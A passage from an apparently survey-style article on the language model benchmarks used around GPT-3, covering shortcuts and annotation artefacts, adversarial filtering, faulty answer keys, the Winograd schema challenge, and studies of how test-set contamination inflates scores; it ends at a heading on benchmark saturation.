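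The form of the answer may also matter. COPA's two options are ordinary clauses, and one is more probable given general patterns in English text. WiC's options are "yes" and "no", and little in ordinary text makes either more likely after a pair of unrelated sentences. Answer form can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-3 scored 76.4% on BoolQ, which also has yes-or-no answers. The Winograd results still suggest that it matters. GPT-3 scored 88.6% when the tester compared the probability of a continuation with each candidate noun, and 80.1% on SuperGLUE's version, where it had to name the noun. Part of that difference may have other causes, since the items are not identical.

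### The average of 42 benchmarks

A graph near the beginning of the GPT-3 paper plots average accuracy at each model size across "all 42 accuracy-denominated benchmarks", which excludes tests scored by perplexity, BLEU or F1. Zero-shot performance improves steadily with model size, and few-shot performance improves faster. Brown and colleagues concluded that larger models make better use of examples, but warned against treating the average as a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

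The warning is justified. The paper reaches 42 benchmarks only by counting every arithmetic operation, every scrambling task and every part of SuperGLUE separately. Arithmetic and scrambling make up 15 of the 42. The average excludes translation, and it also excludes DROP and QuAC, two of GPT-3's weakest results, because their metric is F1. Two-digit addition, which has the same weight as TriviaQA, jumped from 55.5% to 100% few-shot between the second-largest model and the largest, and jumps like this make the few-shot curve steeper. The average also mixes tests where guessing scores 50% with tests where it scores nothing. It gives a rough impression of the trend across model sizes, but the exact figure depends on which 42 tests are included.

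### MMLU

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in September 2020, about four months after the GPT-3 paper. Its 15,908 questions come largely from practice questions for real exams and range from elementary mathematics to law, medicine and moral philosophy. In one physics question, somebody throws a ball downwards instead of dropping it, and the solver has to give its acceleration just after release. The answer is still 9.8 metres per second squared, because only gravity acts on the ball by then.

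Hendrycks's team thought that collections such as SuperGLUE tested linguistic skills and common sense, and wanted a test of what people learn through years of study. GPT-3, the largest model in their first round of tests, scored 43.9% when given five examples, while its smaller versions scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the team estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90%. A smaller model fine-tuned on other question sets scored higher than GPT-3, at 48.9%.

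GPT-3's results varied as much within MMLU as across the older datasets. It correctly answered 69% of the questions on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, and it was generally weak in subjects that require calculation. Hendrycks's team designed MMLU to test models from a prompt, so each subject comes with five solved questions to include in the prompt.

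## Do the test items measure what their names say?

HellaSwag is meant to measure common sense, but its score counts correctly chosen endings. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language model benchmarks. If a test has low construct validity, a high score on it may be irrelevant or even misleading.

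A HellaSwag score shows common sense only if four conditions hold. The ending marked correct must be better than all the others. A solver must need the beginning of the passage to find it. The choice must depend on knowing what usually happens in such a situation, not on spelling, style or length. The video captions and how-to articles that the items come from must also cover enough of everyday life for the result to apply elsewhere. Researchers have found problems on all four points, in HellaSwag and in many other tests of the period.

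### Shortcuts

The best-known early evidence comes from natural language inference, the type of task in RTE and ANLI. To build the datasets SNLI and MultiNLI (the second is part of GLUE), researchers showed crowd workers a sentence, the premise, and asked them to write three more: one definitely true given the premise, one possibly true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the workers' sentences. Without the premise, it still classified 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common answer.

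The workers had fallen into habits. They often contradicted a premise by adding "nobody", "never" or "no", or by writing that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They wrote true sentences by replacing "dog" with "animal" and a beach with "outdoors". They wrote sentences that might be true by adding a purpose, for example that a woman selling bamboo sticks was doing it to provide for her family. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Researchers call such unintended clues annotation artefacts.

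Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into those the classifier had got right ("easy") and those it had got wrong ("hard"). The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that these systems relied heavily on artefacts. However, a system that used only the classifier's clues would have got almost all of the hard items wrong, so the best system must also have made considerable use of the premise.

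Another shortcut uses both sentences but ignores their grammar. If all the words of the second sentence occur in the first, a system can guess that the second follows. This works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but it fails if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". MultiNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that fit the rule and only 261 that contradict it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used templates to generate 30,000 sentence pairs. This rule, or a narrower version of it, gives the wrong answer for half of them. They tested four systems trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four were almost perfect where the rule works but mostly scored below 10% where it fails. Random guessing would score 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

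Adding similar sentence pairs to the training data made the failures less severe, so the training data were probably a large part of the problem.

Story endings have artefacts too. Gururangan and colleagues cite two studies of StoryCloze in which systems trained only on the endings matched the best results of the time. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the second sentence also do well when a language model wrote it. A classifier trained on one model's sentences worked better on other models' sentences than on those of the SNLI workers, which suggests that the models share artefacts of their own.

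Such artefacts mainly inflate the scores of fine-tuned systems. GPT-3 was given far fewer examples, but clues such as bad grammar, which make a wrong answer improbable in any text, could still raise its scores.

### Adversarial filtering

HellaSwag and WinoGrande used adversarial filtering to try to remove shortcuts automatically. A model finds the items it can solve easily, and the researchers replace or delete them.

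HellaSwag's filter repeatedly replaced the wrong endings that BERT recognised most easily. How well this worked depended on which model wrote the wrong endings. When the older model used for SWAG wrote them, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many the filter replaced. When OpenAI's first GPT wrote them, BERT's accuracy on the video captions fell below 30%, close to chance.

The first side effect was that people also struggled with the items, scoring only 60% on the filtered video captions. Zellers and colleagues therefore had workers weed out realistic wrong endings and kept only the 25,000 captions on which workers agreed most. Human accuracy rose to 94%, and BERT's accuracy also rose.

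The finished items have wrong endings that people find absurd but BERT failed to reject. The items were therefore hard because of a weakness in models from 2018 and 2019, and many of them will be easy for a model that detects absurd English better than BERT. Zellers and colleagues saw signs of this when one version of BERT scored 63% on items filtered with a version that had a third as many parameters. They recommended building a new dataset for each generation of models, but other researchers went on using the 2019 version.

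WinoGrande's filter deleted whole items. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, had crowd workers write about 38,000 pairs of sentences in the style of Winograd schemas. Other workers checked them, and about 53,000 single sentences passed. The team then used an algorithm called AfLite:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the sentences and discard these.
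2. Use RoBERTa to convert each remaining sentence into a list of numbers.
3. Train 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random set of 10,000 sentences, and let each one predict the answers for the rest.
4. Calculate for each sentence how many of its predictions were correct. Delete the 500 sentences with the highest share, provided that it is at least 75%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until fewer than 500 sentences qualify for deletion or fewer than 10,000 remain.

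This left 12,282 sentences. In one of the deleted pairs, a monkey plays with balls and ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting, or dull in the other version. The classifiers could solve it by matching a positive word with the thing the monkey likes. Sakaguchi and colleagues regard that as a dataset bias, but one could also call it simple common sense. Gururangan and colleagues similarly point out that a dog is an animal, and that an inference dataset without such cases lacks an important part of the task. They also warn that deletion can create new artefacts. If a filter removes every contradiction that contains "no", then "no" becomes a sign that the answer is not contradiction.

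AfLite also broke up pairs by deleting one sentence and keeping the other. In a Winograd pair, one changed word reverses the answer, so a guess that doesn't depend on that word is right for one sentence and wrong for the other. A sentence without its partner loses this protection. Sakaguchi and colleagues state that about a third of the remaining sentences have no partner. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, counted 56%.

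They also found badly written items among those that remained. One says that a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths, then asks which of the two were square, which the sentence has stated. A filter that deletes the items classifiers get right will also tend to keep items with wrong answer keys, because a good classifier's correct answers to those items are marked wrong. If 1% of the roughly 44,000 sentences in the full collection had a wrong key and all of them survived the filter, they would make up about 3.6% of the filtered set.

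The filter did not keep scores down for long. Kocijan and colleagues report that a fine-tuned system called UNICORN reached 91.2% on WinoGrande, a few points below human accuracy. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 when given only a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

### HellaSwag without the context

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) checked every item in HellaSwag's public validation set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the faults in each item, and people checked a sample of its work. The model agreed with the human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other.

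It found grammatical errors or typos in 30.9% of the story beginnings, 24.1% of the correct endings and 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. In 85.1% of items, at least one wrong ending was implausible in itself, such as advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Errors in the beginning or the correct ending make an item harder, while errors in the wrong endings make it easier.

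The team then deleted the beginnings and ran ten models on the endings alone. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, scored 84% with the beginnings and 62% without them. Random guessing would score 25%. Without the beginnings, all ten models chose the correct ending in 18% of the items, and at least five did in half of the items.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the effect, because many of the unchanged choices were wrong. The length of the endings explains some of it. The smallest Llama 3.2 model scored 72% on items where the correct ending was the longest option and 59% on the rest.

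Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the context plays no decisive role in most items. The scores support a slightly milder conclusion. Qwen did use the context, which raised its score by 22 points, but about 60 of its 84 points came from items it also got right without the context. Those points can reflect skill at recognising well-formed, sensible English, which is useful but is not what the test is meant to measure.

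PIQA, the test of everyday physics, has a similar problem. Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, scored 86.4% on it with the questions and 77.1% without them. On WinoGrande, the same model fell to chance without the sentence. This is only weak evidence of the test's quality, because the options are single words or names, which can't give away the answer by themselves.

### Wrong answer keys and the noise ceiling

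Some items have a wrong or ambiguous answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such items in fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. This method can miss faults, since the models may all agree with a wrong key. They corrected the wrong keys they found, removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, and called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks.

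| Test | Items checked | Removed | Key corrected | Share of model errors due to the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| DROP | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% |
| Winograd schemas | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

Most problems in the reading tests come from questions with too many acceptable answers to list. Some of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions are also nonsense. One crowdworker wrote "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question.

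The Winograd schemas, which experts wrote by hand, had far fewer faulty items, and most of the errors that models made on them in January 2025 were real mistakes by the models. In one schema, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models tested, including OpenAI's o3-mini, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

MMLU has faulty questions as well. Gema, Leang and colleagues had fourteen experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and about half of those had the wrong answer marked as correct. Many faults arose when software copied questions from their sources. In college chemistry, the software sometimes turned part of a long question into option A and dropped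 option D.

Wrong keys limit the score that even a perfect solver can reach, and this limit is the noise ceiling. Take a test with two options per item, in which a share w of the keys is wrong. A solver gives the truly correct answer to a share a of the items, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the wrong keys. Its expected score is

score = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)w

A test score counts both correct answers to items with a correct key and mistakes that happen to match a wrong key. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a solver with a true accuracy of 90% scores about 86%, and a perfect solver scores 95%. A model that scores 97% on this test must have matched at least two-fifths of the wrong keys, even if it answered every correctly keyed item right. Either it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the keys, or it learned the keys in training.

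Gemini judged that a different ending was best in 1.1% of HellaSwag items and that several endings were correct in another 8.0%. If a perfect solver loses all of the first group and half of the second, it scores about 95%, which gives a rough ceiling for the test. The human score is close to this, at 95.6%, so a gap of a few points between two models near this level is weak evidence of a difference in common sense.

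Few tests have had such a check, so *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest score any model has reached in place of the ceiling.

### The rise and fall of the Winograd schema

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test of understanding than the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The name refers to an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but it refers to the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of why a council would refuse a permit to tell who "they" are.

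Levesque set strict conditions for Winograd schemas. People must find both versions of a sentence easy and natural. The meaning of single words must not give away the answer, which rules out a sentence about women and pills where "they" are pregnant. Simple association must not give it away either, which rules out a sentence about a racing car and a school bus where "it" was going fast. The standard set is so small because such sentences are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three pairs an hour.

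For several years the test looked very hard. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on GLUE's version than they would have by always giving the most common answer. A model from Vid Kocijan and colleagues scored 72.5% on the standard set in May 2019, and by November a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande had reached 90.1%.

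*How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) had already asked whether high scores on Winograd schemas and SWAG show common sense. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, answer that such scores do not, partly because some items are faulty. Simple associations are enough to solve 37 of the 273 Winograd sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. Association alone points to the roof, because people repair roofs far more often than trees. Kocijan and colleagues also cite a study in which scores dropped considerably after researchers tightened the scoring and removed artefacts.

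Their main explanation would apply even to flawless items. The designers assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people appear to use it, but models trained on enormous amounts of text could do it in some other way. The schemas also covered little of what people know, with almost nothing on what one person believes about another's beliefs. The test was easy to mark because it asked only for a choice between two nouns, but it didn't ask for the reason behind the choice. On later datasets, models that resolved the pronoun correctly often failed to pick the correct reason.

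In a 2011 email, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without any progress on understanding.

Kocijan and colleagues wrote about models up to roughly the first version of ChatGPT, so their low opinion of those models' common sense may not apply to current ones. Their argument about the test still holds, because a model can score 90% on it without common sense.

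### Can a flawed test still rank models correctly?

Critics object most strongly to what people conclude from the scores. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* compares GLUE and similar collections to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world, with one room for carrots and another for things on walls. The paper argues that a test of general language understanding would need tasks chosen according to a theory of what understanding is. Because GLUE and SuperGLUE were assembled from available tasks, no average over them can represent language understanding in general, however good the individual items are. The paper does not deny that such benchmarks are useful.

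Newer benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, most of them recent, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, almost half used a contested definition. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or error margins to compare models.

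The usual defence is that a test with all these faults can still rank models correctly. The noise ceiling formula gives this some support. If two models have true accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected gap between their scores is (a₁ − a₂)(1 − 2w). With 5% wrong keys, a true gap of ten points shrinks to nine, which still leaves the better model ahead.

Chizhov and colleagues' results also support it. They accept that HellaSwag may help rank models when combined with other tests. The scores below come from their breakdown of each model's answers.

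| Model (parameters) | HellaSwag with context | Endings only |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (32B) | 87% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 84% | 62% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | 70% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 66% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 62% | 47% |
| Granite 3.1 (1B) | 62% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 59% | 44% |
| Pythia (1B) | 46% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B) | 42% | 32% |
| PleIAs (1B) | 41% | 34% |

Testing the models on the endings without the stories changes the ranking only in the last two places, where the models are a point or two apart. The ranking is therefore robust, but it cannot be specific to common sense. It probably reflects general skill with English, which tends to improve along with many other abilities. To show that a test measures one particular ability, researchers would have to find that its scores agree more closely with scores on other tests of that ability than with scores on tests of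 different ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks.

Gema and colleagues argue that faulty items change rankings. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th among several dozen models on all the questions, and first among ten once they removed the faulty ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two rankings cover different numbers of models, and the best of the ten answered only three more of the 43 remaining questions correctly than the worst. The ten models' scores changed much more clearly, from 55% to 60% on all the questions to 86% to 93% on the sound ones.

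The defence holds if the faults affect all the models about equally, the gap is large compared with sampling error, and the conclusion is only that one model is better at this kind of item. It fails if one model has learned a dataset's artefacts or answer keys and the other has not, so it does little to justify comparing a fine-tuned system with GPT-3. It also fails if the models' ranking depends on the mix of items. On HellaSwag's video captions, the smaller version of BERT scored 45.7% and OpenAI's first GPT scored 43.8%, but on the how-to articles GPT scored 40.5% and BERT 37.7%. GPT scored higher overall because the test has more how-to articles than captions.

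Rankings are least informative when scores are close to the noise ceiling. Two models that both answer nearly every sound item correctly can differ only on the faulty items, where the model that agrees more often with an incorrect answer key scores higher.

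## Had the models seen the test questions in training?

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It alone can make a model's answers match the answer key, even where the key is wrong. GPT-3 was at particular risk because most of its training text came from the web, as did many of the texts the test items were based on.

### OpenAI's audit of GPT-3

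Brown and colleagues meant to remove the test items before training. Their software searched the training documents for any sequence of 13 words that also occurred in a test or development set, and cut out the matching words and some of the text around them. It left sequences that occurred in more than ten documents, because most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate. A bug made the software fail on long documents such as books. Training GPT-3 again would have cost too much, so the team tried to measure how far the remaining overlap had affected the scores:

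1. Choose a sequence length for each dataset, usually 13 words, but as few as 8 for datasets with short items and only 2 for most of the word-scrambling tasks.
2. Flag every item that shares at least one sequence of this length with any training document.
3. Remove the flagged items. The rest form the "clean" subset.
4. Compare GPT-3's score on the clean subset with its score on all the items. A lower clean score suggests that memorised items raised the total.

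The team searched all the text it had collected for test questions, but GPT-3 trained on only 40% of the documents from its main web source. Some of the flagged questions may therefore never have appeared in its training data.

| Test | Items flagged | Score, all items | Score, clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 99% | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 94% | 69.8 | 68.4 |
| DROP | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 |
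| Winograd | 60% | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| RACE, high school | 45% | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| PIQA (development set) | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| German to English | 25% | 43.0 | 40.8 |
| TriviaQA | 17% | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| HellaSwag | 2% | 79.3 | 79.2 |

A quarter of the benchmarks had more than half of their items flagged, but excluding the flagged items barely changed most scores. Benchmarks with more flagged items did not show larger drops. Brown and colleagues concluded that either their method greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect.

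The three reading tests at the top of the table support the first explanation. In every overlap the team inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. Since the passage is also in the prompt, having seen it in training is only a small advantage. The clean subsets of these tests are also too small or unusual to be very informative. QuAC's clean subset has 38 items, and GPT-3 scored ten points higher on it than on the whole test.

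Many of LAMBADA's passages really were in the training data, but GPT-3 scored almost the same on the clean ones. The Children's Book Test and the four Wikipedia-based perplexity tests that OpenAI had used for GPT-2 overlapped almost completely with the training data, so the team could not extract a clean subset and reported no results for them.

### PIQA and Winograd

GPT-3 scored 89.9% on PIQA's 526 flagged items and 79.3% on its 1,312 clean ones. With that many items, the gap is too large to be chance. The crowd workers who wrote PIQA used web pages, some of which were in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 may have remembered those pages, or the items workers copied from them may be easier.

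Brown and colleagues tried to decide between these explanations by comparing GPT-3 with a model about 25 times smaller, which they expected to memorise much less. If memory caused the gap, the smaller model's score should have fallen less on the clean subset. It fell by a similar amount, which suggested that the flagged items were easier for any model. They could not prove this because they had no copy of GPT-3 trained without those pages.

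For Winograd, the paper's text says 45% of schemas were flagged, but its table lists 164 of 273, which is 60%. The team confirmed by hand that 132 schemas were in the training data, though in a different format from the test's. GPT-3 scored 2.4 points lower on the 109 unflagged schemas than on the full set. The margin of error for so few items is about 6.5 points, so the drop could easily be chance.

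### How reliable is a search for shared words?

A paraphrased or translated test item shares few long word sequences with the original, so this kind of search will usually miss it. The search also flags harmless text. In the word-scrambling tasks, it mostly found palindromes and other trivial cases, such as "kayak = kayak". The remaining items were harder on average, so the clean score fell for a reason unrelated to memorization.

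Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, tested search rules of this kind by deleting the flagged documents from the training text and training small versions of GPT-2 from scratch on the rest. In some cases this removed more than 30% of the text, yet the models did about as well on the tests as models trained on the full text. Many of the flagged documents evidently gave the models no advantage.

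The same team also planted SQuAD's test items and their answers in the training text, which raised the model's F1 from 9.1 to 11.5. It then sorted the items by overlap, as an audit would. The contaminated model scored 10.2 on the items with the most overlap and 11.4 on the rest. The comparison did not reveal the contamination, and could hardly have done so, because the model had seen every item and the sorting apparently used only the original text, without the planted copies. A real audit would fail in the same way if its search missed the copies that mattered, because its "clean" items would also be contaminated and both groups would score too high.

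Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, argue that audits like OpenAI's looked for matching sequences that were too long. They compared four ways of measuring overlap on 13 benchmarks, using models whose training text they could search. For each, they estimated the performance gain as the score on all items minus the score on the clean ones. For PIQA and Llama 1, an early Meta model with 65 billion parameters, the estimated gain was at most about 4 points with sequences of ten or more tokens. With sequences of eight tokens, the share of items with any overlap doubled from 34% to 68%. With eight tokens and the best measure for each test, the estimated gain was at least 10 points on both PIQA and HellaSwag.

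These larger estimates may include effects other than memorization. Eight tokens can be an ordinary phrase, such as "to make every square inch of the". HellaSwag is scored by likelihood, so a common phrase in the correct ending makes that ending more probable even if the model has never seen the item. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility. For each test, they also chose the rule that gave the strongest evidence of a gain, and they acknowledge that this can favour rules that merely pick out easy items. Their work weakens confidence in OpenAI's small estimates but doesn't establish that the larger ones are correct.

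### Planting test items on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination directly by planting some test items in the training data and leaving others out. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, adding one copy of SQuAD's passages to the training data raised F1 by 0.7 points, while adding the passages with their questions and answers raised it by 2.4. This supports OpenAI's view that the passages alone did little to help GPT-3, although the small model in the experiment could barely do the task.

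In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added items from seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and MMLU, to the training data. They repeated these items between 4 and 144 times and held out 10,000 others for comparison. The table gives accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline known as Chinchilla scaling.

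| Parameters | Unseen items | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test questions in the training text raised the largest model's accuracy by more than 15 points. The 774-million-parameter model gained about as much, and Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could raise its accuracy by up to 3 points. A single copy of 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003% of that model's training text.

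The effect shrinks when a model trains on more new text. For the smallest model, 12 copies raised the score by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of training, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, the team planted all the copies early and then continued training on new text. After five more Chinchilla amounts, the model no longer scored higher even on items repeated 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated this experiment and found that the model still scored significantly higher on the items with 144 copies after the same amount of further training, so the effect of heavy contamination may not always disappear completely.

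Larger models also forget test questions they saw in training. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-7B, and trained it on four copies of each item from four tests, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of this gain had disappeared, though about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

GPT-3 trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter, so it had much less opportunity to forget test items it had seen. The planted items had the strongest effect on large models with little training text for their size, and a few real copies with answers could therefore have raised GPT-3's scores considerably. Most of its scores barely changed when the flagged items were removed, which suggests that few of those items were copies with answers, unless the search missed many other such copies.

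These experiments also weaken OpenAI's argument about PIQA. The largest model in the table above learned test items from four copies. The smaller model in OpenAI's comparison had several times as many parameters, about 7 billion, so it could well have memorised some of PIQA's source pages too. The similar drop is still some evidence that the flagged items were easier, since larger models generally memorise more, but it doesn't rule out memorisation.

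### What form does a harmful copy take?

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens and planted test items in the training text up to 256 times. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA. More training text weakened the effect, as in Bordt and colleagues' experiments. When the *Hubble* team planted items only in the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain them.

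The models mostly memorised particular items and, apart from small gains in a few settings, did no better on unseen items from the same tests. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs with opposite answers. When one sentence of a pair had been planted in the training data, the models did worse on the other than on entirely new sentences, probably because they had memorised the first sentence's answer.

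The format of the planted questions also mattered. Training on WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions did not help when the test asked the model to fill in the blank, and adding more copies lowered accuracy. The Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training data also had a different format from the test, so they may have helped it little. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions failed to answer the original questions. Overlooked paraphrases may therefore matter less than critics of word searches fear, at least for models of this size. However, models trained on paraphrased biographies did learn the facts in them. On a trivia test, that kind of learning is hard to separate from the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

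Having seen translation test items in training raises scores consistently only when the source sentences appear with their translations. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) discarded the WMT test items that already overlapped with their training data, then added the remaining ones to the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Adding sentence pairs in the same format as the test raised the larger model's score by up to 30 BLEU points and the smaller one's by about 9. Adding only the original sentences or only their translations had small and inconsistent effects. On the German-English test, the overlaps that Brown and colleagues inspected were in one language only, mostly snippets of news. Overlap is therefore probably not why GPT-3 scored about 2 BLEU points lower on the clean sentences. There may be another cause, such as easier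 sentences among those flagged for overlap.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) extends these experiments to tests with longer written answers. It reports on models trained with copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size, and additional new text again diluted the effect. The study also used a fitted curve to estimate how well a model could predict the test's text after unlimited training on clean data. Models trained with a single copy of the test predicted its text better than that estimate. This does not mean that one copy produces a perfect score, because predicting the text of a solution is easier than solving the problem.

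### Estimates in later model reports

Developers have continued to publish audits, but with different methods. For GPT-4, according to Singh and colleagues, OpenAI searched its training data for three random 50-character strings from each test item. OpenAI again concluded that contamination had little effect overall.

Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that only HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU appeared to have benefited from contamination. According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), Meta flagged 848 of the 10,042 HellaSwag items, and the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 7.4 points higher on those items than on the others. An independent check that searched for the items online produced nearly the same figures. Because only 8.4% of the items were flagged, this gap adds about 0.6 points to the overall score.

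One year later, Meta's estimate for the same test was more than twenty times as large. Meta's researchers largely followed Singh and colleagues' advice in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They searched for sequences of eight tokens and, for each test, chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gain.

| Test | Items flagged | Gain, 8B model | Gain, 70B model | Gain, 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
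| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| BoolQ | 96% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 21% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| QuAC | 99% | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande | 6% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Llama 3's training data may contain more copies of HellaSwag than Llama 2's, but the change in method probably explains much of the increase. Meta could not produce a usable estimate for DROP, RACE or MMLU. The method flagged so many MMLU items that too few clean ones remained for comparison.

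The estimated gains on HellaSwag and PIQA are almost the same for the smallest Llama 3 model and the largest, which has 50 times as many parameters. In the experiments with planted test questions, larger models gained more from the same copies. If memory explained most of the 14 or 15 points on HellaSwag, the largest model should have gained the most. The similar gains fit better with the flagged items being easier for every model. This isn't conclusive, because a stronger model also answers more items correctly without memory and so has less to gain from it. Singh and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar pattern in Llama 1.

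### How much of the rise can contamination explain?

Whether contamination could explain GPT-3's records depends on the test. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 beat the previous record by 18 points, and in the audit its scores on all items and on clean items differed by only 0.4 points. To explain that record, contamination would have to be far more common than the audit suggests. On PIQA, GPT-3 beat the record of 79.4% by about three points, but its score on the clean development items was lower, at 79.3%. If memorization caused the whole difference, GPT-3 was only about level with the previous best system.

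It is harder to tell how much of the later gains came from contamination. Meta estimated that it added about 15 points to Llama 3's HellaSwag score. Even that is less than half of the 32 points between BERT's score in 2019 and GPT-3's in 2020, and part of it probably reflects easy items. Contamination also cannot be the only reason models reached the top of these tests, since Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with hidden test sets saturate at similar rates. But it could easily account for a gap of a few points, which is enough to change the order of two strong models.

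*LeakScale* (2026) argues that researchers should measure contamination by controlling what a model sees in training and recording how its score changes, because text that matches a test question may not affect the score, and text that does distort the score may not obviously match. So far, experiments that deliberately add material from the GPT-3 suite's tests to training data have used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Their results may not hold for models that are many times larger and have also been instruction-tuned. Outsiders cannot even search most commercial models' training data for overlap, because the developers do not release it.

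## Which of the tests have saturated, and why?

On many of these tests, the best models now score within a few points of each other, and researchers call such tests saturated. However, they use the word in three senses, and a test can be saturated in one sense but not another.

### Three meanings of saturation

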